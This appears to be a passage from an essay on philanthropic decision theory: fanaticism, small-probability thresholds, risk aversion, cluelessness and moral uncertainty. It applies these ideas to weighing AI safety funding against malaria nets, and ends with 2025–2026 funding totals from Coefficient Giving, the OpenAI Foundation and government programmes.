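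In one argument, he considers a donor who would never give up 1,000 certain lives for a one-in-a-billion chance of saving more, however many more. If she would give up one certain life for such a chance, her ranking changes just because both numbers of lives are multiplied by 1,000, even though the thousandth life is worth as much as the first. If she wouldn't give up even the most trivial certain benefit, then somewhere between one in a billion and certainty there must be two almost identical probabilities such that she considers an astronomical benefit at the lower one no better than a trivial benefit at the higher one.

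Many economists avoid fanaticism by capping how much an outcome can count. If saving more than a trillion people counts the same as saving a trillion, a one-in-a-billion chance of saving any number of people is no better than saving 1,000 for certain. Wilkinson objects that how close the world is to the cap depends on everything of value that ever happens, including in ancient Egypt. A donor who learned that the ancient Egyptians were happier than she had thought might have to change her mind about a donation today, even though the donation can't affect them.

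A cap on the value of averting a catastrophe would also have to be low to reverse the longtermist comparison. By Greaves and MacAskill's figures, $100 spent on AI safety has a one-in-a-trillion chance of averting a catastrophe, while $100 spent on bed nets saves 0.025 lives. Bed nets do better only if averting the catastrophe counts for less than 25 billion lives, about three times the number of people alive today.

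### Rounding small probabilities down to zero

Bradley Monton proposes ignoring very small probabilities rather than changing how outcomes are valued. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, he argues that people who maximise expected utility will sometimes end up needlessly poor and close to death. One example is Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger asks for someone's wallet and promises an astronomical reward tomorrow. If the promise is large enough, an expected utility maximiser should hand over the wallet even if there is only a minute chance that the stranger is honest. Monton would treat that chance as zero.

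People often ignore small probabilities, but Wilkinson thinks this behaviour is poor evidence of what is reasonable. In one study, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. In another, mock jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a 1-in-100 chance of a false match as when it had a 1-in-a-million chance. Few people would defend ignoring a 1% risk once they had thought about it.

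A rule for ignoring very small probabilities needs a threshold, and there is no obvious place to set it. Nick Smith argues that people can't calculate with perfect precision, so a rule that lets them ignore impossible outcomes must also let them ignore almost impossible ones. Wilkinson replies that the new rule would also need a margin of error, which would raise the threshold, and that repeating this step would eventually let people ignore every outcome.

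Any threshold also has the problem that what it excludes depends on how outcomes are divided up. Suppose there is a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe in the next hundred years, and a donor ignores anything less likely than one in a million. She should clearly take the catastrophe seriously. But she could also divide it into separate possibilities by month and by ten different causes. That makes 12,000 possibilities with an average probability of 1 in 1.2 million, so she could ignore most or all of them.

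*Some thoughts on fanaticism*, a forum post, suggests grouping similar outcomes before applying the threshold. That helps, but the donor still has to decide which outcomes are similar enough to group. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, adds that someone who ignores every risk below a threshold treats those risks alike, however much they differ in probability or severity.

Beckstead and Thomas offer a better version of the rule. The donor ranks all the possible outcomes by value and, except to break ties, ignores the very best and the very worst, up to a total probability of, say, one in a million at each end. How finely she divides the outcomes no longer matters. Beckstead and Thomas still reject the rule because it is an extreme form of timidity.

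Fanatics also face problems. Suppose someone tosses a coin until it lands tails, and saves two people if that happens on the first toss, four if it happens on the second, eight on the third and so on. Each possibility adds one expected life, so the expected number of lives saved is infinite. But the number actually saved will be finite, so someone who maximises expected value would always exchange it for another round, even if the new round saved slightly fewer people at every stage. She would predictably swap a better gamble for a worse one. Beckstead and Thomas also show that reckless theories value any chance of an infinite benefit above every finite benefit, so a fanatic might have to spend her life pursuing remote chances of eternal bliss.

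Because every option has such drawbacks, some philosophers doubt that one rule can cover all cases. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* compares decision theory to classical mechanics, which works at ordinary speeds but not at extreme ones. He argues that some objections to moderation apply only to its less plausible versions and that the rest apply equally to fanaticism. Eric Schwitzgebel's blog post *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024) goes further and recommends doing without the theory when it leads to paradox. According to Tarsney's *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (2026), a rational person may be fairly fanatical or fairly cautious, but can't hold either attitude in its most sweeping form. All of these views allow the donor from the opening example to save the 1,000 people, but she still has to judge whether giving to AI safety research is the same kind of gamble.

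### The chance that one grant is decisive

Two probabilities are easy to confuse here. Many experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% or more, which nobody would round down to zero. The chance that a particular grant averts the catastrophe is far smaller. The table assumes, with Greaves and MacAskill, that $1 billion removes 1% of the risk and that smaller sums achieve their share:

| Amount given | If the risk is 0.1% | If the risk is 1% | If the risk is 10% |
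|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 100 million |
| $1 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 million |
| $1 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

Even in the first column, spending $1 billion is more likely to make a difference than wearing the helmet in Greaves and MacAskill's comparison, since cycling 35 miles carries only about a one-in-a-million risk of death. For small donors, the closest everyday precaution is wearing a seat belt on a one-mile drive, which lowers the risk of death by about one in a billion, but Greaves and MacAskill suspect that people do this for other reasons. They tentatively trust their judgement about what society should do and distrust intuitions about very low probabilities.

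Whether a donor who ignores very small probabilities should also ignore her grant's effect depends on which probabilities she ignores. Under Beckstead and Thomas's version of the threshold, she ignores extreme *outcomes* that are very unlikely. An AI catastrophe with a probability of 1% is much too likely to ignore, so a grant that lowers its probability to 0.99999999% still counts. A forum summary of Tarsney's paper *Against Anti-Fanaticism* describes realistic choices as either moving a little probability from a much worse outcome to a better one or modestly improving every outcome. If the donor instead rounds down to zero the chance that *her grant* makes the difference, she counts no benefit from it.

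With a threshold of 1 in 100,000, even the first rule would exclude Arthur's catastrophe, which has only a one-in-a-million chance of happening. It might also exclude futures in which people settle the galaxy, and the donor would then have to rely on lower estimates of the future population.

Voting shows why it would be odd to ignore every small chance of making a difference. Suppose one vote has a 1-in-10-million chance of deciding an election, and the better government would benefit 50 million people by the equivalent of $100 each. The vote is worth $5 billion / 10 million = $500 in expectation, which seems a good reason to spend an hour voting. A donor who gives $1 million to AI safety has the same chance of being decisive if the risk of catastrophe is 1%. But the voter has evidence from polls and past results about how close the election will be, while the donor has only rough guesses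 about what her money achieves.

Vaccination is a weaker comparison. If a disease kills one unvaccinated child in 100,000, a parent who has a child vaccinated will almost certainly not save that child's life. But a health service that fully protects 10 million children prevents about 100 deaths and is practically certain to prevent some. AI safety donations don't add up to near certainty, because they all affect the probability of the same event. Even the programme of five million donations that lowers everyone's risk by half a percentage point has a 99.5% chance of preventing nothing. But if each donor ignored chances below one in a million, nobody would fund the programme.

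### Disliking failure and disliking disaster

A donor may give small probabilities their full weight and still hate the thought of having achieved nothing. Suppose she values her contribution by the square root of the number of lives she saves, so that saving four times as many people seems only twice as good. For Arthur's $1 million, nets are worth √240, or about 15.5, and the research is worth √100,000,000 / 2,000,000 = 0.005. Nets are then about 3,100 times better than the research, compared with about five times better on expected deaths alone.

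The first donor is averse to risk because they want to be sure of having helped. Another donor may be averse to risk because she wants the world to avoid terrible outcomes, whoever's money prevents them. Suppose she thinks that ten times as many deaths are 12.6 times as bad. In Arthur's choice between the research and the ten patients, the research then does about 25 times as much good as the treatment, instead of five times.

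Monton's argument that people live only once could support the first donor. Maximising expected value works well for someone who takes similar gambles often enough for the results to average out, but a single life is too short for that when the chances are tiny. Wilkinson replies that the world's outcomes depend on countless people's decisions, and that if they all maximise expected value, even very unlikely gambles eventually pay off. Suppose 1,000 donors can each either save one person for certain or take an independent 1% chance of saving 200. If they all choose the certain option, they save 1,000 people, while if they all gamble, they save 2,000 on average and have a 97% chance of saving at least 1,000. But donors who each value their contribution by the square root of the number of people they save would all choose the certain option.

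This is a good reason for donors as a group not to worry about which of them makes a difference. It supports funding AI safety research less than it seems to, because the donors to that research aren't taking independent gambles. Wilkinson's reply would apply to them only if they were counted as part of a much larger group whose members also work on many unrelated risks.

Some people mainly dislike *unclear* odds. In an example from Daniel Ellsberg, one urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another holds red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people prefer to draw from the first urn, whichever colour they must bet on. A donor with this preference might choose bed nets over AI safety research because trials give her a fair idea of what nets do.

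Greaves and MacAskill think the preference is irrational, though other philosophers defend it. They add that an altruist who has it should care about how uncertain the world's outcome is rather than how uncertain her own contribution is. Suppose someone will win $100 if a ball drawn from the second urn is red. If she is also given a bet that pays $100 if the same ball is black, she is certain to win $100, even though nobody knows the odds of either bet. Similarly, the risk of extinction is already very uncertain, with estimates from about 1% to 50%, and they see no reason why work to reduce it should make the world's prospects more uncertain.

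Tarsney uses uncertainty about the rest of the world to defend many long shots without relying on expected value. Suppose a donor's best guess at how many good lives the universe contains could easily be wrong by far more than 10¹⁵. Saving 1,000 people makes it very slightly more likely that the total exceeds any given number. A one-in-a-billion chance of saving 10¹⁵ people can raise that likelihood about 1,000 times as much, whichever number she picks. To conclude that she should take the gamble, she need only accept that an option is better if it gives a higher chance of reaching every level of value. The argument works only if the probabilities she assigns to very large totals don't fall too quickly. It also won't persuade a donor who cares about her own contribution, since that doesn't depend on the rest of the universe.

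### Effects nobody can foresee

These arguments assume that a donor can make a reasonable guess about the odds. Some philosophers doubt that anyone can do this for the long-run effects of a donation, a problem they call cluelessness.

Even a shopping trip has enormous effects that nobody can predict. It delays other people by a few seconds, which can change which children they conceive and so who lives in every later century. Hilary Greaves argued in a 2016 paper that the shopper needn't worry about these effects. They cancel out in expectation, because the shopper has no more reason to expect good ones from going out than from staying at home.

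Greaves thought the problem was much harder when there were specific reasons on both sides. Bed nets save children, which may increase the population, but parents who expect their children to survive may have fewer. A larger population could speed up scientific progress or put more strain on the environment. Any of these effects could matter more in the long run than the lives saved now, and they don't cancel out merely because nobody knows how to weigh them.

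Andreas Mogensen drew a more radical conclusion in *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021). If the evidence doesn't support a single probability, a donor may have to use a range of them. Mogensen finds it plausible that she may then choose any option unless another is better on every probability in the range. The long-run effects of saving lives are so uncertain that she might have no obligation to fund malaria nets rather than a charity that grants wishes to seriously ill children.

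Very little uncertainty is enough to produce this result. On the cautious population estimate, a side effect that changed the risk of extinction by 1 in 400 million would matter as much as all the lives saved by spending $1 billion on nets. Nobody can show that such a large programme has no effect of that size, or tell whether the effect would be good or bad.

The range is even wider for AI safety research. Suppose a donor thinks two estimates are reasonable: that $1 billion lowers the risk by 1 in 100,000, and that it raises the risk by 1 in a million because it helps companies build powerful systems sooner. The money is then worth anything from 1 billion lives saved to 100 million lost. Even if nets had no side effects, neither option would be better on every estimate, so Mogensen's rule would allow her to choose either.

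Greaves and MacAskill reply that funding AI safety research is unlike going shopping, since it may well have its intended effect. They leave open whether people should use ranges of probabilities. If people should, they don't think a reasonable range for AI safety spending would include estimates as low as 0.001 lives per $100, though they are more confident that 0.001 would be unreasonable as a best guess. Their reply addresses the possibility that the research achieves almost nothing. Under Mogensen's rule, however, funding nets is permissible if even one reasonable estimate implies that the research does more harm than good. Such an estimate is hard to rule out, given the argument that safety methods speed up AI.

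Donors may also overlook entire categories of effects. Greaves and MacAskill imagine longtermists in the Middle Ages, who might have tried to spread Christianity by force because they had never considered how much science could achieve. People today are probably missing something equally important. Greaves and MacAskill reply that a donor can include everything she hasn't thought of as one more possibility in her estimate, and that it is still reasonable to act on what she knows now. This reply defends her against the charge of irrationality, but it would also have defended the medieval longtermists.

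None of this favours nets over AI safety research if the far future counts, because the long-run effects of nets are also unknown. Greaves and MacAskill accept that nets could be the best way to improve the far future, but they think this unlikely because it would be a suspicious coincidence if the charity that helps most today also helped most over the next million years.

A donor who counts only people alive now avoids most of the problem of unforeseeable effects, because she can ignore anything that happens after about a century. Trials and surveys measure much of the remaining effect of bed nets, but they can't show whether AI safety research is more likely to prevent a disaster in those people's lifetimes than to bring one closer.

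## How funders divide money when they are unsure which view is right

A funder has to spend her budget before anyone settles whether future lives count or whether tiny claims add up. She may think longtermism is probably wrong and still not be sure enough to ignore it. Suppose she has $100 million and gives longtermism a 10% credence, meaning that she thinks it 10% likely to be right. The other 90% goes to a view on which only people alive today count. On Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figures, her options look like this:

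| | If longtermism is right (10%) | If only present lives count (90%) | Average, weighted by credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 100 million lives | 8,000 lives | about 10 million lives |
| Malaria nets | 25,000 lives | 25,000 lives | 25,000 lives |

The simplest rule is for a funder to act on the view she finds most likely. If that view favors bed nets, she spends all the money on them. But she would do the same even at odds of 51 to 49, however much would be at stake if the other view were right.

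### Weighing each view by its stakes

Many philosophers would instead treat moral uncertainty like any other uncertainty. On this approach, a funder multiplies the value each view assigns to an option by her credence in that view, then adds up the results to get the option's expected moral value. She chooses the option with the highest expected moral value. AI safety's is 400 times that of nets. Since every dollar moved to nets lowers the total, she gives the whole $100 million to AI safety, although she thinks the view that favours it is probably false.

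The main objection is that the view with the largest numbers determines how the money is divided, even if the funder thinks that view is very unlikely to be right. Here a credence of 1 in 5,900 in longtermism would be enough, or 1 in 59 trillion on Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of 10²⁴ future lives. Someone who is uneasy about acting on tiny probabilities of catastrophe has at least as much reason to be uneasy about acting on tiny probabilities that a moral theory is true.

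The method doesn't always favour longtermism, though. If humanity faces a constant 20% risk of extinction per century, as in Thorstad's example, the same $100 million of AI safety spending is worth about 50,000 lives to a longtermist. The weighted average falls to 12,200 lives, and the funder gives everything to nets unless her credence in longtermism is above about 40%.

The calculation also needs a common unit. The obvious one is the value of saving a living person, because people on both sides agree about that and differ over whether to count future people as well. But she could instead assume that the gap between the better and the worse option matters equally on each view. AI safety then scores 1 on longtermism and 0 on the other view, and nets score the reverse. With the same credences as before, the averages are 0.1 for AI safety and 0.9 for nets, so she would now give all the money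 to nets.

Anti-aggregative views are even harder to convert into a number of deaths. If a funder counts the wrong of letting Arthur's ten patients die as infinitely bad, even the slightest credence in such a view determines her decision. If she counts it as equivalent to some number of deaths, the view gives her no basis for choosing the number.

### Letting the views bargain

Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed imagining a parliament in which each moral view has delegates in proportion to its credibility. The funder's parliament has 10 longtermists and 90 delegates who count only present lives. If each delegate controls an equal share of the budget, $10 million goes to AI safety and $90 million to nets. Anti-aggregationists could also have delegates, without anyone having to decide how many lives a wronged patient is worth.

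The split depends on the parliament's rules. Under a simple majority vote, all the money goes to nets. Economists often use John Nash's solution, in which the parties maximise the product of their gains over what they would get without a deal. If the money would stay in the bank without a deal, and each side's gain is weighted by its share of seats, AI safety gets $14.7 million. This is a little more than the longtermists' 10% share because the majority values AI safety about a third as much as it values nets. If each side would instead spend its own share without a deal, neither can gain without the other losing, and AI safety gets $10 million.

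The main objection to the parliament is that its splits depend too little on the stakes. If the longtermists' estimate were a million times higher, all these splits would stay practically the same. That protects the funder from extravagant estimates, but it also stops her from responding to good evidence that the stakes are enormous on a view she finds unlikely.

A fixed split can also leave both sides worse off than a deal between them would. Suppose a funder has $100 million a year for two years. A malaria emergency doubles the value of health money this year, and a breakthrough doubles the value of AI safety money next year. If she gives 90% to health and 10% to AI safety in both years, health gets the equivalent of $270 million in ordinary years and AI safety gets $30 million. If the longtermists give up this year's $10 million in return for an extra $10 million next year, health gets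 $280 million and AI safety gets $40 million.

### When the best projects run out

If each extra dollar does as much good as the first, a funder who maximises expected moral value will put all the money in one place. If the best projects run out, the same funder can divide a large budget. One difference between what Greaves and Tarsney call minimal and expansive longtermism is how fast the best projects run out.

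Minimal longtermists believe that philanthropists, people choosing careers and some policymakers should put much more into reducing a few technological risks, including AI. Once this work receives enough funding, which might be less than 2% of world GDP, near-term spending could again be the better choice. Expansive longtermists believe that there are many ways to improve the far future and that effects on it determine the value of nearly every choice. They believe this would remain true even if more than half of world GDP already went to improving the far future. Greaves and Tarsney think the standard arguments support only the minimal version.

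In one model of the question of resources, the world spends money on reducing existential risk and on present consumption. Returns to both are logarithmic, so each doubling of spending adds the same benefit, and the value of one more dollar is inversely proportional to the amount already spent. The world starts by spending 0.001% of its GDP, about $1 billion a year, on existential risk. Suppose that, at this level, another dollar spent on existential risk does 10 times as much good as a dollar given to someone living on $500 a year.

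Giving everyone in the world $500 a year would take 4% of GDP. Raising risk spending tenfold, to 0.01%, would make the two kinds of spending equally valuable at the margin. The best split keeps that ratio of 400 to 1, so just under 0.25% of GDP goes to existential risk. If the starting advantage is *k* instead of 10, the same steps give

**best share of world GDP = *k* / (*k* + 4,000)**

A planner with only a 10% credence in longtermism would divide *k* by ten, if risk spending did nothing of value on her other view:

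| Starting advantage over cash for the very poor | Best share of GDP if longtermism is certain | With 10% credence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 0.25% | 0.025% |
| 100 times | 2.4% | 0.25% |
| 1,000 times | 20% | 2.4% |
| 10,000 times | 71% | 20% |

Greaves and Tarsney report that some longtermists think longtermist spending is at most 10 times as valuable as the best near-term spending, while others think it is at least 10,000 times as valuable. They think the evidence is compatible with both views. Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figure, 4,000 times the value of nets, is toward the high end of that range. GiveWell rates nets in the DRC at about 16 times the value of cash, which would make the advantage over cash 64,000 and the best share 94% of world GDP. A share that high is a reason to distrust either the 4,000 figure or the model. The model relies on logarithmic returns, for which the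 case is inconclusive, and on people sharing the remaining consumption equally.

How a single funder should divide her money also depends on the size of her budget. Suppose other funders already spend $1 billion a year on AI safety, and at that level another dollar for it has four times the expected moral value of a dollar for nets. Suppose also that returns to nets stay constant, while returns to AI safety fall until the two are equal at $4 billion in total AI safety spending. A funder with $5 billion should then put $3 billion into AI safety and $2 billion into nets, while one with $100 million should fund only AI safety.

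Where the rest of the money goes depends on how many other long-term projects are worth funding. Greaves and Tarsney find some promising, such as better forecasting, space settlement and investing money for altruists to spend centuries from now. They are much less sure that anyone can permanently improve moral values or political institutions, because so many people have tried for so long. They also describe two futures in which longtermists get their way. In one, most people work on preventing catastrophes and live on rice and beans. In the other, the specialised projects soon run out, and the next best protection comes from good government, education and prosperity, which also help people now. They find the first future somewhat less plausible. In the second, a longtermist and someone who cares only about the present would fund many of the same things.

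### How Coefficient Giving divides its money

Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* lists four worldviews that guide the funder's grants: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and one that includes animals. A worldview here combines moral values with beliefs about evidence and about how change happens.

Coefficient Giving's main argument is that these worldviews have no common scale. People who count animal suffering equally with human suffering disagree with their critics about what matters, and Coefficient Giving sees no neutral way to compare how much is at stake for each side. It therefore divides money mostly by how credible it finds each worldview, which is close to how the parliament works. It admits that the lack of a common scale is a controversial philosophical claim, that its approach doesn't maximise impact by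 any single standard, and that it has no precise formula for the split.

The funder's second argument for dividing its money is that returns diminish as more is spent in one area, which would be true even if the competing views could be compared on a common scale. It also expects to learn from working in several fields and to be able to move money quickly if its views change. These reasons apply to very large budgets, and it thinks smaller donors can sensibly concentrate on one area. It also concedes that a philanthropist can take bigger risks than an investor, since philanthropy has no equivalent of going bankrupt.

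The argument from incommensurable values seems weakest for the choice between AI safety and health. If the case for AI safety depends on people alive today, both kinds of spending avert deaths, and a funder can compare them by cost per expected death averted. That comparison is extremely uncertain, but the uncertainty is about facts rather than values. A forum post, *EA “Worldviews” Need Rethinking*, supports diversification but argues that the usual list of worldviews doesn't justify giving so much to global health charities when both longtermist and animal causes compete for the money.

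According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August alone. Its largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the technical part of the portfolio grew from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. In that March letter, Coefficient Giving warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically this year.

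Coefficient Giving's global health and wellbeing grants totaled over $400 million in 2025, including those for farm animals, according to its *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026). In 2026, the $1 billion for GiveWell's recommendations alone is more than twice that. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) calls the increase a one-off surge from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, which supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money.

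The two causes are getting similar amounts in 2026, but this doesn't show that Coefficient Giving considers them equally important. Both budgets grew because it expects many new donors and wants organisations to be ready for their money. Within health, it tries to make the last dollar equally valuable wherever it is spent. Each dollar must now do at least as much good as giving $1,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year, which is half the previous requirement and closer to GiveWell's minimum. Its leaders disagree about diversification even within health. According to Coefficient Giving, its chief executive, Alexander Berger, sees some extra value in GiveWell's grants because they are safer and better supported by evidence than most of the others, while Otis Reid thinks the cost-effectiveness requirement already accounts for this.

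Coefficient Giving says work on AI is urgent because transformative AI may arrive within the next few years and the world isn't ready. This argument doesn't appeal to future generations, though the funder's description of the catastrophic risk worldview does mention events that could permanently limit humanity's potential. Someone who expects the danger this soon doesn't need longtermism to care about it, because nearly everyone a disaster could kill has already been born.

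### The OpenAI Foundation and governments

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, could become a much larger funder. It held about $167 billion in OpenAI shares and rights to shares at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), but gave away only about $41 million that year. In October 2025 it promised $25 billion without giving a deadline (WTOP News, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*, 2026). In March 2026 it also set a goal of giving at least $1 billion over the following year. IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) reported in December that the foundation had approved $1 billion in grants in eight months and paid out hundreds of millions.

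The $25 billion is only partly for AI safety. It covers two programmes, one for life sciences and curing diseases and one for what the foundation calls AI resilience. The first $100 million for life sciences supports work on diseases such as Alzheimer's. Nobody yet knows how many lives such research will save, so in that respect it is more like AI safety research than malaria nets. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba says the foundation is finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants for four areas: preventing engineered pandemics, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. He doesn't say how much of that is for model safety.

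Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who heads the resilience programme, says the foundation chose these areas for their "large, near-term risks and immediate impact". Someone who counts only people alive today could also accept that reasoning. The foundation has a financial interest that most funders lack, because nearly all its wealth depends on the success of a company that sells AI models, and it wants to pay for independent tests of such models.

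Government spending is harder to add up. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs the Alignment Project, a fund for independent research. BusinessToday's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* puts the fund at more than £27 million ($34 million). That total includes OpenAI's contribution, so not all of it is public money, and it leaves out the institute's own research and testing. The fund's typical grants are between £50,000 and £1 million. Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution is nearly five times as large as the fund.

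Shulman and Thornley proposed that the US government spend up to $10 billion over ten years on AI safety and governance. One private funder is now committing money at about that rate. But a government that accepted Shulman and Thornley's argument would have to create a budget for this work. Greaves and Tarsney point out that other officials or the courts would stop a transport minister who tried to give her department's money to AI safety research.

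### AI safety spending beside health aid

The sums announced for AI safety in 2026 add up to roughly $1.0 billion to $1.2 billion. The lower figure is Coefficient Giving's expected total alone, and the higher one also includes all of the OpenAI Foundation's resilience grants and the whole Alignment Project.

| Funding | 2025 | 2026 | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, Coefficient Giving only | $351 million | over $1 billion expected | Technical research, security and fieldbuilding |
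| AI safety, the three funders above | no comparable total | $1.0 to $1.2 billion | Also some pandemic, cybersecurity and child welfare work |
| Health grants by GiveWell | $418 million | about $1 billion expected | Programmes chosen for cost-effectiveness, many paid for by Coefficient Giving |
| International health aid | $39.1 billion | probably lower | Aid for every kind of health work in poorer countries |

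The GiveWell figures come from GiveWell (2026), and the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation estimated the health aid total. The total excludes what poor countries spend on their own health services, which no donor controls.

The AI total could be too high or too low. It counts commitments, some of which cover several years, so organisations will spend less in 2026 than funders promise. For example, Coefficient Giving's $68 million for Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, is for three years. But the total omits smaller donors, most government work and everything AI companies spend on their own safety teams. Zaremba calls the companies' spending substantial but gives no figure. Their joint Frontier Model Forum fund for outside researchers, at just over $10 million since late 2023, is too small to change the total much.

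Coefficient Giving alone committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024, so an earlier estimate that the world spent just over $100 million that year now looks too low, or at least very narrow. Health aid is still more than 30 times as large as the announced AI safety funding. But GiveWell, which funds the kind of health programmes a cost-conscious donor would choose, expects to give away about as much in 2026 as Coefficient Giving commits to AI safety.
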